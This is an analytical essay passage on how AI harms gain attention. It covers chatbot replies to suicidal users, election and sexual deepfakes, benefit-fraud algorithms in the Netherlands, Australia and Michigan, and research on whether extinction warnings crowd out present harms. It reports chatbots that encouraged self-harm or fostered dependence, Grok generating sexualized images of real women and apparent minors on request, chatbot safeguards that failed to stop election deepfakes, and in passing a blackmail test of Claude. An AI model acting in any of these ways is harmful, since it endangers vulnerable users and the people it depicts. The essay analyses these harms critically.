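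The fall in the harm rate depends almost entirely on the shares of bad replies. OpenAI measured those shares on what it called "challenging" conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model presumably does worse on these conversations than on typical ones, so a 60 percent share of bad replies is probably too high for 2024. OpenAI also graded its own models, and the estimate assumes that everyone used the default model.

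Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. Character.AI had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and services like it tend to agree with users instead of challenging them. An estimate based on ChatGPT could easily miss a worsening problem on the kind of app Setzer used.

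The yearly totals also don't show that undesired replies rose and then fell. On the same assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week received one in January 2024. As use grew, the number rose to roughly 140,000 in July 2025. By December it had fallen to about 29,000, although seven times as many people were using chatbots as in January 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single year.

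In these figures, the largest drop in the share of bad replies came with the release of GPT-5 on August 7, almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit could not have caused it. The lawsuit may have contributed to the October update, which brought a smaller drop.

Mengesha and colleagues call a risk "mitigating" when exposure rises and the harm rate falls, and "escalating" when the harm rate rises. Their model gives "mitigating" a weight of only 58.6 percent here, with 31.6 percent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 percent for "escalating". One reason the weight for "mitigating" isn't higher is that they allowed for errors of about a factor of 2 in each harm total and 1.5 in each exposure total. If the true number of bad conversations was 1.5 million in 2024 and 6 million in 2025, both within that margin, the harm rate would have risen from 37.5 percent to 50 percent.

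These margins do not seem to explain all of the doubt. According to the paper, its model treats a trend as flat if it changes by less than about 5 percent. A direct calculation with that rule and the same margins gives "mitigating" a weight of about 82 percent. Either the model assigns labels less readily than the rule implies, or the published weight is too low.

### What the incident databases recorded

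A reader who relied on incident databases would have seen a far more alarming trend. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for relevant cases and estimate how many harms each entry described. They also searched the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically and is run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

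| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database: harms those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor: people harmed, without duplicates and composite reports | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
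| Estimated harm rate | 60% | about 33% | down by nearly half |

Two composite reports account for almost all of the apparent increase in the AI Incident Database. One assessed chatbot personas that appeared to promote suicide and other harms. The other was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Publishing that figure made 2025 look thousands of times worse than 2024, while companies that didn't publish one had no such effect on the count. The other ten matching entries for 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers drew out bad replies, and a warning from the American Psychological Association about Character.AI's chatbots.

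An undesired reply is also very different from a death. The category includes replies that only fail to discourage someone, and the estimate doesn't cover what happened to people afterward. The databases count cases in which somebody has alleged a link to a chatbot, and an allegation doesn't show causation either.

Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. As more people use chatbots, more of those who die will have confided in one beforehand, even if chatbots have no effect on suicide risk. Finding out whether chatbots raise the risk would therefore require comparing people who use them with similar people who don't. It would also require counting people whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help, who rarely appear in lawsuits or the news.

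### Dependence and other slow harms

In both lawsuits, the families describe months of growing attachment before the death. Such attachment seldom enters the record unless it ends in a death. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving AI and children from three databases and recorded one main harm to the child in each, where the report allowed it. Psychological harms accounted for 409 incidents, second to harms to children's dignity, which mostly involved sexual images. The most common psychological harms were compulsive use (79 incidents), self-harm (69) and declining health (66).

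The entry for Setzer's death shows how such a count can miss a slow harm. Jiao and colleagues classified the death as a physical harm because they recorded the outcome that news reports described. His attachment to the chatbot appears only in a separate field for what went wrong, as "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design". If his months of attachment had led only to loneliness and poor grades, there would probably have been no lawsuit, news story or entry.

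Jiao and colleagues argue that dependence, subtle persuasion and lasting emotional difficulties often go unreported because they build up in private and seldom produce an event that can be dated. Their data cannot prove this because they contain only reported cases. They do include 79 cases of compulsive use, so some slow harms are recorded as incidents. Every case in the data came through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or company, so none is a child's own account.

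Surveys and company data give a better idea of how many people might be affected. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 52 percent of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions and 12 percent said they used them for emotional support. OpenAI's October 2025 post reported that 0.15 percent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the same share as show signs of suicidal planning. Attachment isn't necessarily harmful, and some lonely people may benefit from it, but the figure suggests that dependence could affect many people without producing incident reports.

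### Whether the remedies fit the cases

The two deaths drew lawmakers' attention to a real problem, but the duties lawmakers created address only part of it. OpenAI says that ChatGPT told Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and his family agrees in its complaint that the chatbot sometimes gave him crisis resources. If so, a duty to make crisis referrals would have changed little in his case. The requirement to prevent harmful content about suicide is much closer to what the family alleges went wrong. If OpenAI's tests are a fair guide, its new models were already giving considerably fewer harmful replies before California's law took effect.

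The reminders that a chatbot is an AI have a similar weakness. The Raines' complaint alleges that their son came to believe he had a genuine emotional bond with an AI product, not that he mistook ChatGPT for a person. A reminder every three hours might interrupt a long session, but it corrects a misunderstanding he may not have had.

Jiao and colleagues argue that checking one reply at a time cannot catch a case like Setzer's, because months of conversation can do harm without any single message breaking a rule. They recommend assessing whole conversations, giving parents some view of them, requiring a response when a child shows signs of self-harm, and turning off companion features for minors by default. OpenAI's admission about long conversations supports the first proposal. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors addresses dependence more directly than anything in California's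 law, but it requires knowing users' ages and removes a source of support from teenagers who found the chatbots helpful.

The focus on teenagers also leaves gaps in protection for adults. Parental controls and age limits would not have helped the three adults in the ChatGPT cases. California's rules on suicidal content and referrals protect adults too, but its reminders are mainly for minors.

The reports that California will require from 2027 won't supply the missing rate, either. The number of referrals will rise as more people use chatbots or as a company gets better at detecting distress, so a company with a safer chatbot could report a higher number. A useful report would give the number of conversations about suicide and the share with a bad reply, broken down by age group, with replies graded by someone outside the company.

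## Deepfakes: feared election fakes and widespread sexual images

A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to do or say something they did not. The same technology can imitate a president's voice or turn a teenager's photo into a fake nude. In 2024 politicians and newspapers worried mostly about election deepfakes, although sexual ones were already far more common.

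### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters there received a phone call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It told them to stay home and "save your vote" for November. Government Technology puts the number of people called at about 5,000, while Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* says up to 20,000. Nobody has shown that the call kept anyone from voting.

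According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired him. Kramer admitted it and said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI. If that was his motive, he was an availability entrepreneur who created his own striking case. But he was facing prosecution, which gave him good reason to claim that motive.

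Within three weeks, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, paid $1 million, half of what the FCC had first sought, as WBUR (2024) reported. A jury acquitted Kramer of all criminal charges in June 2025, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

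The FCC (2024) proposed the fine for "spoofing", which means disguising the number a call comes from, so Kramer could have faced the same penalty if he had hired a human impersonator instead of using AI.

### What the counts found

The robocall seemed to confirm many people's fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum had called false information the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it. Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote.

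The best-known check on these predictions is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's list of AI use in elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes.

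For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that a similar fake made without AI, using an actor or a photo editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite counts of "cheap fakes", which are misleading clips and pictures made with ordinary editing or taken out of context. These outnumbered AI fakes by seven to one in the American election and by more than 20 to one in Bangladesh.

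The WIRED list contains only what journalists noticed. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries, though it starts earlier. Neither list would include a fake that fooled everyone. The cost estimates show that nobody needed AI to make any one of these fakes, but someone who wants a thousand of them will care whether each one costs $1 or $300. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that getting people to see false content is harder than making it, and that those who believe it mostly agreed with its message already.

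The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, also found no significant evidence that AI changed election results in 2024. PolitiFact quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the US campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief. It also quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties, an effect that a study of election results would miss.

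### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI-made political content was widespread in the United States. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes how researchers kept a running list of political ads made or enhanced with AI by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer, and having staff look for signs of AI. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the October update.

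| 2026 report | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | not given |
| September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | 27% |

According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), the post-election total was $187 million, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure of less than $50,000. The researchers published their first count of this kind only in May 2026, so part of the increase may come from their looking harder. They also call their totals an undercount because AI use is often impossible to detect.

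These ads differ from what people had feared. The robocall came from a hidden source and passed for the real Biden, whereas most of the 2026 ads had a named sponsor who paid to air them. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. One shows him singing in a dress, and few viewers can have mistaken it for news footage. An ad by his opponent, Ken Paxton, is harder to classify. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), it used a synthetic Talarico to deliver the real Talarico's remarks with some wording changed and some context removed. A viewer could be misled about what he had said even after reading a label that the video was AI.

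Most of the new laws nevertheless require labels. Stewart and Littau (2026), in *The Right to Lie with AI?*, count 20 states with laws against false images or recordings of candidates. Greenwood counts 30 that require some kind of disclaimer. There is still no federal law. Stewart and Littau find that the First Amendment strongly protects false political speech, which makes an outright ban hard to defend in court. This helps explain why most states ask only for disclosure, as The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) found. The low share of labeled ads doesn't prove that sponsors broke these laws, since the ads ran in 34 states, not all of which require a label.

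### Did the alarm prevent the harm?

Election fakes may have been scarce in 2024 because so many people were prepared for them. The best example is the robocall, where regulators identified the culprit, announced a large fine and made the phone company pay, all before the general election. PolitiFact notes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it, as one would expect if the punishment had deterred others.

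AI companies also refused many requests. OpenAI said that in the month before the election, ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates. Most of the requests may have been meant as jokes, but if one in a thousand was meant to deceive voters, that would be 250 attempts, several times the number of deceptive cases on WIRED's worldwide list.

The new laws are a weaker explanation. Public Knowledge's *So Far, the Biggest Threat to Election Integrity in 2024 Isn’t Deepfakes* points out that many came only weeks before the vote. Kapoor and Narayanan add that much the same fears before the 2020 election did not come true either, although far fewer rules existed then.

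Because states adopted their laws at different times, researchers could get better evidence by comparing similar races before and after a law took effect, in states with a law and without one. They would also have to count fakes made with ordinary editing. If a law only leads people to switch from AI to ordinary editing, AI fakes will decline while voters see as much deception as before. AI companies could also let outsiders read a sample of refused requests to see how many were attempts to mislead.

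The 2026 election offers another test. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes experiments by the Brennan Center, a legal institute, that found serious flaws in chatbots' safeguards. Most of the chatbots could not recognize AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. If safeguards prevented a large number of covert fakes in 2024, flaws like these should have let some through in 2026. Checking this would require a list of covert fakes from 2026, compiled the way WIRED compiled its list for 2024, because the advertising totals mostly measure openly sponsored ads.

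On current evidence, the alarm probably helped prevent a second robocall. It is a less convincing explanation for why AI fakes were few everywhere, including in countries that did little about them.

### Sexual images before and after Taylor Swift

Alarm about AI in elections can do some good, but *Don't Panic Yet*, a Knight Institute paper, warns that a focus on election misuse can divert attention from other harms. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves list sexual images made without consent among the real dangers of AI.

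Most deepfake videos have been pornographic since at least 2019. That year the company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online, and 96 percent were pornography made without the subject's consent. Another company, Security Hero, counted more than 95,000 in 2023, 98 percent of them pornographic. Nearly all the people in the pornographic videos were women, and most worked in entertainment.

Both companies searched public websites, which attract visitors with famous names, so their counts make a famous singer look like a typical victim. A picture that one pupil makes of another rarely ends up on those sites. Surveys find victims among ordinary adults and teenagers. Before the Swift images appeared, Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2 percent said that someone had made or shared a sexual deepfake of them or threatened to.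 In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology covering the 2023–24 school year, 15 percent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Later in 2024, one in 17 teenagers surveyed by the child-protection group Thorn said they had been victims themselves.

These figures can't show whether the problem grew after January 2024, because the surveys used different questions and covered different groups. The 15 percent is especially easy to misread, since hundreds of pupils may have heard about the same image. Still, even 2 percent of adults is a large number of people, and very few of them appeared in the news.

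Late that January, sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. One post got about 45 million views in about 17 hours before X suspended the account. The news site 404 Media traced the images to a group on the messaging app Telegram, whose members were strangers to Swift and had used a free Microsoft image tool. Fans reported the images en masse. Within days, X temporarily blocked searches for Swift's name, the White House called the images alarming, and Microsoft tightened its tool's filters.

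In October 2023, when Elliston Berry was 14, a boy at her Texas school made fake nudes of her and several friends from ordinary photos and shared them on Snapchat. Her family spent almost nine months trying to get the images removed, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted Snapchat. Also in October 2023, boys at a New Jersey high school made fake nudes of Francesca Mani, who was also 14, and other girls.

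### From the school cases to the Take It Down Act

Congress already had a bill on sexual deepfakes when the Swift images spread. Representative Joseph Morelle had introduced it in May 2023, and Mani was campaigning for it in Washington about a week before the images appeared. Within days, a group of senators responded to the images by proposing the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share such images. The Senate passed it in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

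Swift's case drew wide attention to the subject, but the bill that became law and provided the main remedy owed more to the schoolgirls, especially Berry. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry testified for it at a hearing in Texas. Cruz argued that it should not take a phone call from a senator to get such images removed. Melania Trump later supported the bill, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

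The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including deepfakes, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and that month the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it to the FTC online, according to the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

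A 48-hour limit would have done little for Swift, because the most popular post was gone in 17 hours, after millions of people had seen it. It would have spared Berry nine months of asking for removal. Swift's case therefore mainly helped people without her influence, which is unusual.

The Act helps other victims less. The duty to remove an image begins only when someone finds it and complains, so it doesn't help a girl who doesn't know the image exists. It also doesn't cover copies that pupils keep on their phones. The criminal penalties are also a poor fit, since many perpetrators are children themselves and federal prosecutors seldom charge children. The Act doesn't ban making such an image for private use, and it gives victims no right to sue.

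### Grok and the makers of the tools

Those gaps became more visible in the first days of 2026. Users on X had discovered that they could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to show her in a bikini or in even less clothing. Grok posted the images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and did not check how many began as photos of real people, so its estimate isn't a count of victims. The *New York Times* estimated 1.8 million sexualized images over nine days.

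Governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own by the end of the month. X first restricted image generation to paying users and then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people. The Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act a second time.

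Many of the victims were ordinary women who had posted a photo, which made them more typical than Swift. But the setting was unusual, because most people who make such images use a "nudify" app in private, where journalists can't count the results. On X, one company ran both the tool and the platform, so pressure on that company could achieve a lot at once. The Take It Down Act would have been of limited use even if its removal duty had already been in force, because it covers nudity and sexual acts, and a picture of someone in a bikini generally shows neither.

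Minnesota has since passed a law banning nudification technology itself. The law grew out of a case that received much less attention than Swift's or Grok's, in which a man used a nudify site to make sexual images of more than 80 women, many of whom knew him. There was no sign that he had shared the images, so the women learned that he had apparently broken no law. xAI sued in July 2026 to block the ban. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for Grok or the apps but thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. If the court agrees, women in cases where the images aren't shared will need a narrower law.

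## Benefit-fraud systems: large harms that were slow to become news

The women in the Minnesota case could at least see the fake images and find out who had made them. Dutch parents who lost their childcare benefits in the 2010s often couldn't learn what they had supposedly done wrong, and few can have known that software had helped to single them out. The tax authority had begun reclaiming large sums from parents by 2008, more than twelve years before the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

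### How the Dutch system treated parents

The Netherlands pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the account afterward. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), from 2013 the authority used a "risk classification model" to help choose which applications to check. The model had learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It scored each new application by adding up points on several dozen factors. Applications with low scores were approved automatically, while those with the highest scores went to an official, who received no explanation of the score.

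One factor in the risk model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty that this did not make nationality a risk factor, which is hard to accept, because not being a citizen raised an applicant's risk score. Some retellings get this factor wrong. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), which collects disputes over algorithms, says the system treated dual nationality as a risk factor, but a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports would have counted as Dutch on a yes-or-no question. The discrimination also went beyond the model. The cabinet later admitted that officials had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaians, for example, officials investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

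A high score led immediately to a suspension of payments, but the largest debts came from a rule that had nothing to do with software. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises European states, describes the tax authority's "all or nothing approach". Parents who could not prove all their childcare hours, or their own share of the cost, had to repay the whole year's benefit. In an invented example, a family has €10,000 in childcare bills, receives €9,600 in benefit and must pay the other €400 itself. If the parents could prove only €300 of their share, the tax authority would reclaim the full €9,600. Demands could go back five years, so the same shortfall every year would create a debt of €48,000.

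Parents whom officials had marked as fraudsters automatically received a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they owed more than €3,000. This label barred them from repaying in installments. Between 2012 and 2019, about 25,000 to 35,000 people received it, and the Venice Commission cites a finding that it was unjustified in 94 percent of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had failed to record their reasons properly or to tell the parents what they were, so it doesn't show that all of those parents had done nothing wrong.

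The scandal was only partly a case of harmful AI, though people often cite it as one. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect. The country's highest administrative court had endorsed the all-or-nothing rule in 2012, before the model came into use. Ms. Gonçalves Tavares, a single mother of three, received a demand for €125,000 in 2009, so the model cannot have selected her. According to a summary from the University of Antwerp, the algorithm was "extremely accurate at discovering mistakes", and the fault lay with a law that tolerated none. If that is right, a more accurate model would have ruined more parents, because it would have found more of their mistakes.

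### How many families

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognized 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the recognized parents were not victims. Each received at least €30,000, so the mistaken payments would total at least €600 million. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, but said that nobody could give a reliable figure without reassessing every file.

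Even on the lower count, about 24,000 families suffered. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed over 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Some of those removals might have happened anyway, although a committee concluded in 2025 that the scandal was a major cause. None of these totals measures how many families the risk model picked out.

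### From the first letters to the fall of the government

By 2010 the press had noticed the repayment demands but covered them as a story about fraud. Some childminding agencies had forged contracts or claimed for extra hours, and the tax authority was recovering the money from the parents. *The exhibition texts in English*, from the Dutch tax museum (Belasting & Douane Museum), recounts that members of parliament asked whether the state could pursue the agencies instead. The minister replied that applicants were responsible for what they submitted and could go to court.

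In 2013 a more striking story broke about ringleaders who had brought people from Bulgaria to register as Dutch residents, claim housing and healthcare benefits, and then go home. The museum puts the sum at 0.05 percent of all benefits paid. The scheme relied on false addresses and did not involve childcare, but the outrage pushed the government into a general crackdown on benefit fraud, with new investigation teams and more than 200 extra inspectors who had to recover enough money to cover their own cost. The government had been tightening its rules since 2011, so the Bulgarian story did not start the harsh treatment of parents, but it made that treatment worse and harder to oppose.

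One of the new teams assumed that 80 percent of the people it looked at were "bad". In a case known as CAF 11, it stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents who used one childminding agency, and eventually found no fraud. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband owned the agency, fought the tax authority over the case from 2014. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the treatment of 232 of the families involved.

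The tax authority already knew. That March its legal adviser Sandra Palmen had written that stopping benefits by group was unlawful, and had recommended compensation. Nobody acted on the memo, and parliament did not see the full text until December 2020. (By 2026 Palmen was the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents.)

National attention came only in late 2018, when Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL began publishing revelations. In October 2019 the highest administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing rule. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called what had happened an unprecedented injustice, and the cabinet resigned the next month.

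### Australia and Michigan

Two systems elsewhere did similar damage with simple automation and no machine learning. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took people's yearly income from tax records and divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits in the second, the system would show earnings of A$500 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and treat the student as overpaid. People had to disprove the debt themselves, often with years-old payslips.

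The government claimed at least A$1.7 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. Early in 2017 officials acknowledged that about one in five people who had answered the first letters owed nothing. The method itself was flawed, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a given fortnight. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

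Between 2013 and 2015, a Michigan system called MiDAS compared the records of unemployed people with those of their former employers. If the two differed, it sent out a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing reply as grounds for a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest. The state agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85 percent of the 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Accounts of the case usually give 93 percent, which comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings. Staff had played some part in a further 22,589 findings, and the error rate for those was lower but still 44 percent.

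| | Netherlands | Australia | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Self-learning risk scores, plus manual fraud hunts | Averaging of yearly income | Fixed rules for comparing records |
| People harmed | 43,753 recognized, perhaps 20,000 of them wrongly | About 433,000 faced debt claims | About 40,000 falsely accused |
| Known error rate | 94% of gross-negligence labels unjustified | No legal basis for debts from averaging alone | 85% of fully automated fraud findings wrong |

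The error rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the three systems. They do show that the harm had little to do with how sophisticated the software was. The Australian scheme reached by far the most people, and its core calculation was a division by 26, so an inspector who looked only for machine learning would have missed it.

### Why the stories did not spread

These harms reached people one letter at a time. To a neighbor or a local reporter, each case looked like a private dispute about paperwork, and the people who received the letters could not know how many others had received them. The damage also came late. When a couple divorces or loses its home three years after a tax demand, the demand is only one of several possible causes.

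The Dutch parents also had no explanation to give others. The tax authority consistently refused to say which evidence was missing, and its own officials didn't know why the model had flagged someone. A mother testifying about her son's conversations with a chatbot can describe what it wrote to him, but these parents could only show the sum they were told to repay and say they didn't understand it.

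Being accused of fraud discredited the people best placed to complain. One parent quoted by the Belasting & Douane Museum described how other people reasoned: "if the taxman says it, you must have done something wrong, right?" Another hid the trouble from most acquaintances out of shame. Few people could have won approval in 2013 by defending someone the state had called a fraudster, so the social pressure that helps drive an availability cascade encouraged silence instead.

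Institutions make this worse when they defend themselves. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* sorts their usual responses into types, including denying responsibility, downplaying harm and conceding a little to gain time. The Dutch finance ministry's handling of the Palmen memo fits the last type well, since the ministry first gave parliament a version without the most important passages.

### What finally moved courts and parliaments

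Individual cases drew attention to the harm in all three places. Robodebt's legal basis collapsed when Deanna Amato, with help from a legal aid service, challenged her debt. At the royal commission that followed, Jennifer Miller described the debt notices her son had received before he died by suicide. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". In Michigan, people who had lost wages and tax refunds to false findings won the right to sue the state for damages. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why institutions abandon such systems, includes another American benefits case, in which a lawsuit made a secret formula public and the court found the formula "arbitrary".

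But testimony alone had not been enough. Dutch parents told their stories to judges for years, and the highest court ruled for the tax authority almost every time. The CAF 11 case was different because González Pérez had obtained internal documents and the Ombudsman could compare 232 families. One parent's account could be dismissed by saying she had filled in a form wrongly, but it was much harder to say that of 232 families whose benefits had all stopped because of the agency they used. In 2023, after the government had fallen, Gonçalves Tavares became the first victim to testify to a second parliamentary inquiry, which concluded that the authorities had been "blind to people, blind to justice".

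Once the parents' accounts were widely accepted, officials became afraid to check them. According to NL Times, the 20,000 parents in dispute received compensation on the ground that the tax authority had stopped their benefits without sending a warning letter. Officials said from the start that records showed letters to many of them, and government auditors have since confirmed that the records are accurate. NRC's sources say the responsible politicians blocked the use of the records because they feared appearing to mistreat citizens again. The ministry says it chose to believe the parents because people widely assumed the records were incomplete. Under either explanation, the government accepted claims that its own files contradicted, after earlier disbelieving nearly everyone.

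### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds these harms out

Critics of alarm about AI often say that it draws attention away from harms like these. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to dispute, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting apocalyptic fears distract policymakers. These critics reason that newspapers, budgets and parliaments have limited room, so making room for doomsday fears leaves less for other harms. But that room could come from subjects unrelated to AI, or worry about one danger of a technology could make people more alert to its others.

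Talk of human extinction through AI cannot explain why the three scandals took so long to surface. All three had come to light by the end of 2019, and extinction became a prominent political subject only in 2023. The Dutch parents' story competed for sympathy with the one about Bulgarian fraud.

The best-known test for the years since then is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024 they ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then answered questions about various outcomes, including whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how much they would matter.

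The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

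This is decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weak evidence about how harms compete for attention, because people can give two dangers the same high rating, but a newspaper can lead with only one story. The experiments also measured opinions right after a single reading, and years of frightening news, such as the coverage of Claude's blackmail test, might have a different effect. Most importantly, the experiments measured concern, while the Dutch parents would have needed news coverage, research funding or a committee's time.

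Hoes states the finding cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. The paper's title leaves out that qualification, and the commentary *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, treating the distraction claim as simply untrue.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned some negative effect of AI. The researchers used a language model to sort the effects into types, and an article could count under several. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 percent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9 percent. Existential risks appeared in only 7.2 percent. Discrimination and bias,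 which is part of the legal category, appeared in 13 percent, nearly twice the share for existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a later study of six countries by the same researchers, also found that socioeconomic and environmental risks led the coverage, though it used much the same method and period.

So catastrophe did not dominate the news in those years. But the 27-country figures pool nearly three years, so they can't show whether extinction displaced other subjects when it entered the headlines in 2023. The researchers also compared 1,060 of the model's labels with their own and found that about 15 percent were plainly wrong. And the sample could include only articles that used one of 41 AI-related keywords, so it could easily have missed reports that described Robodebt as a welfare scandal, as many did.

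There is even less evidence about funding. In August 2023, at the height of the extinction debate, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years. A few grants like this make a sudden collapse in funding unlikely, but they don't show how much such groups would have received without the extinction debate.

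Lawmakers have paid attention to both catastrophic risks and present harms. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week and since revoked, covered discrimination and job losses as well as extreme dangers. The laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes that followed in 2025 dealt with present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. They have an interest in finding messages that work, but if they are right, warnings of catastrophe draw less attention away from other harms than critics of those warnings suppose.

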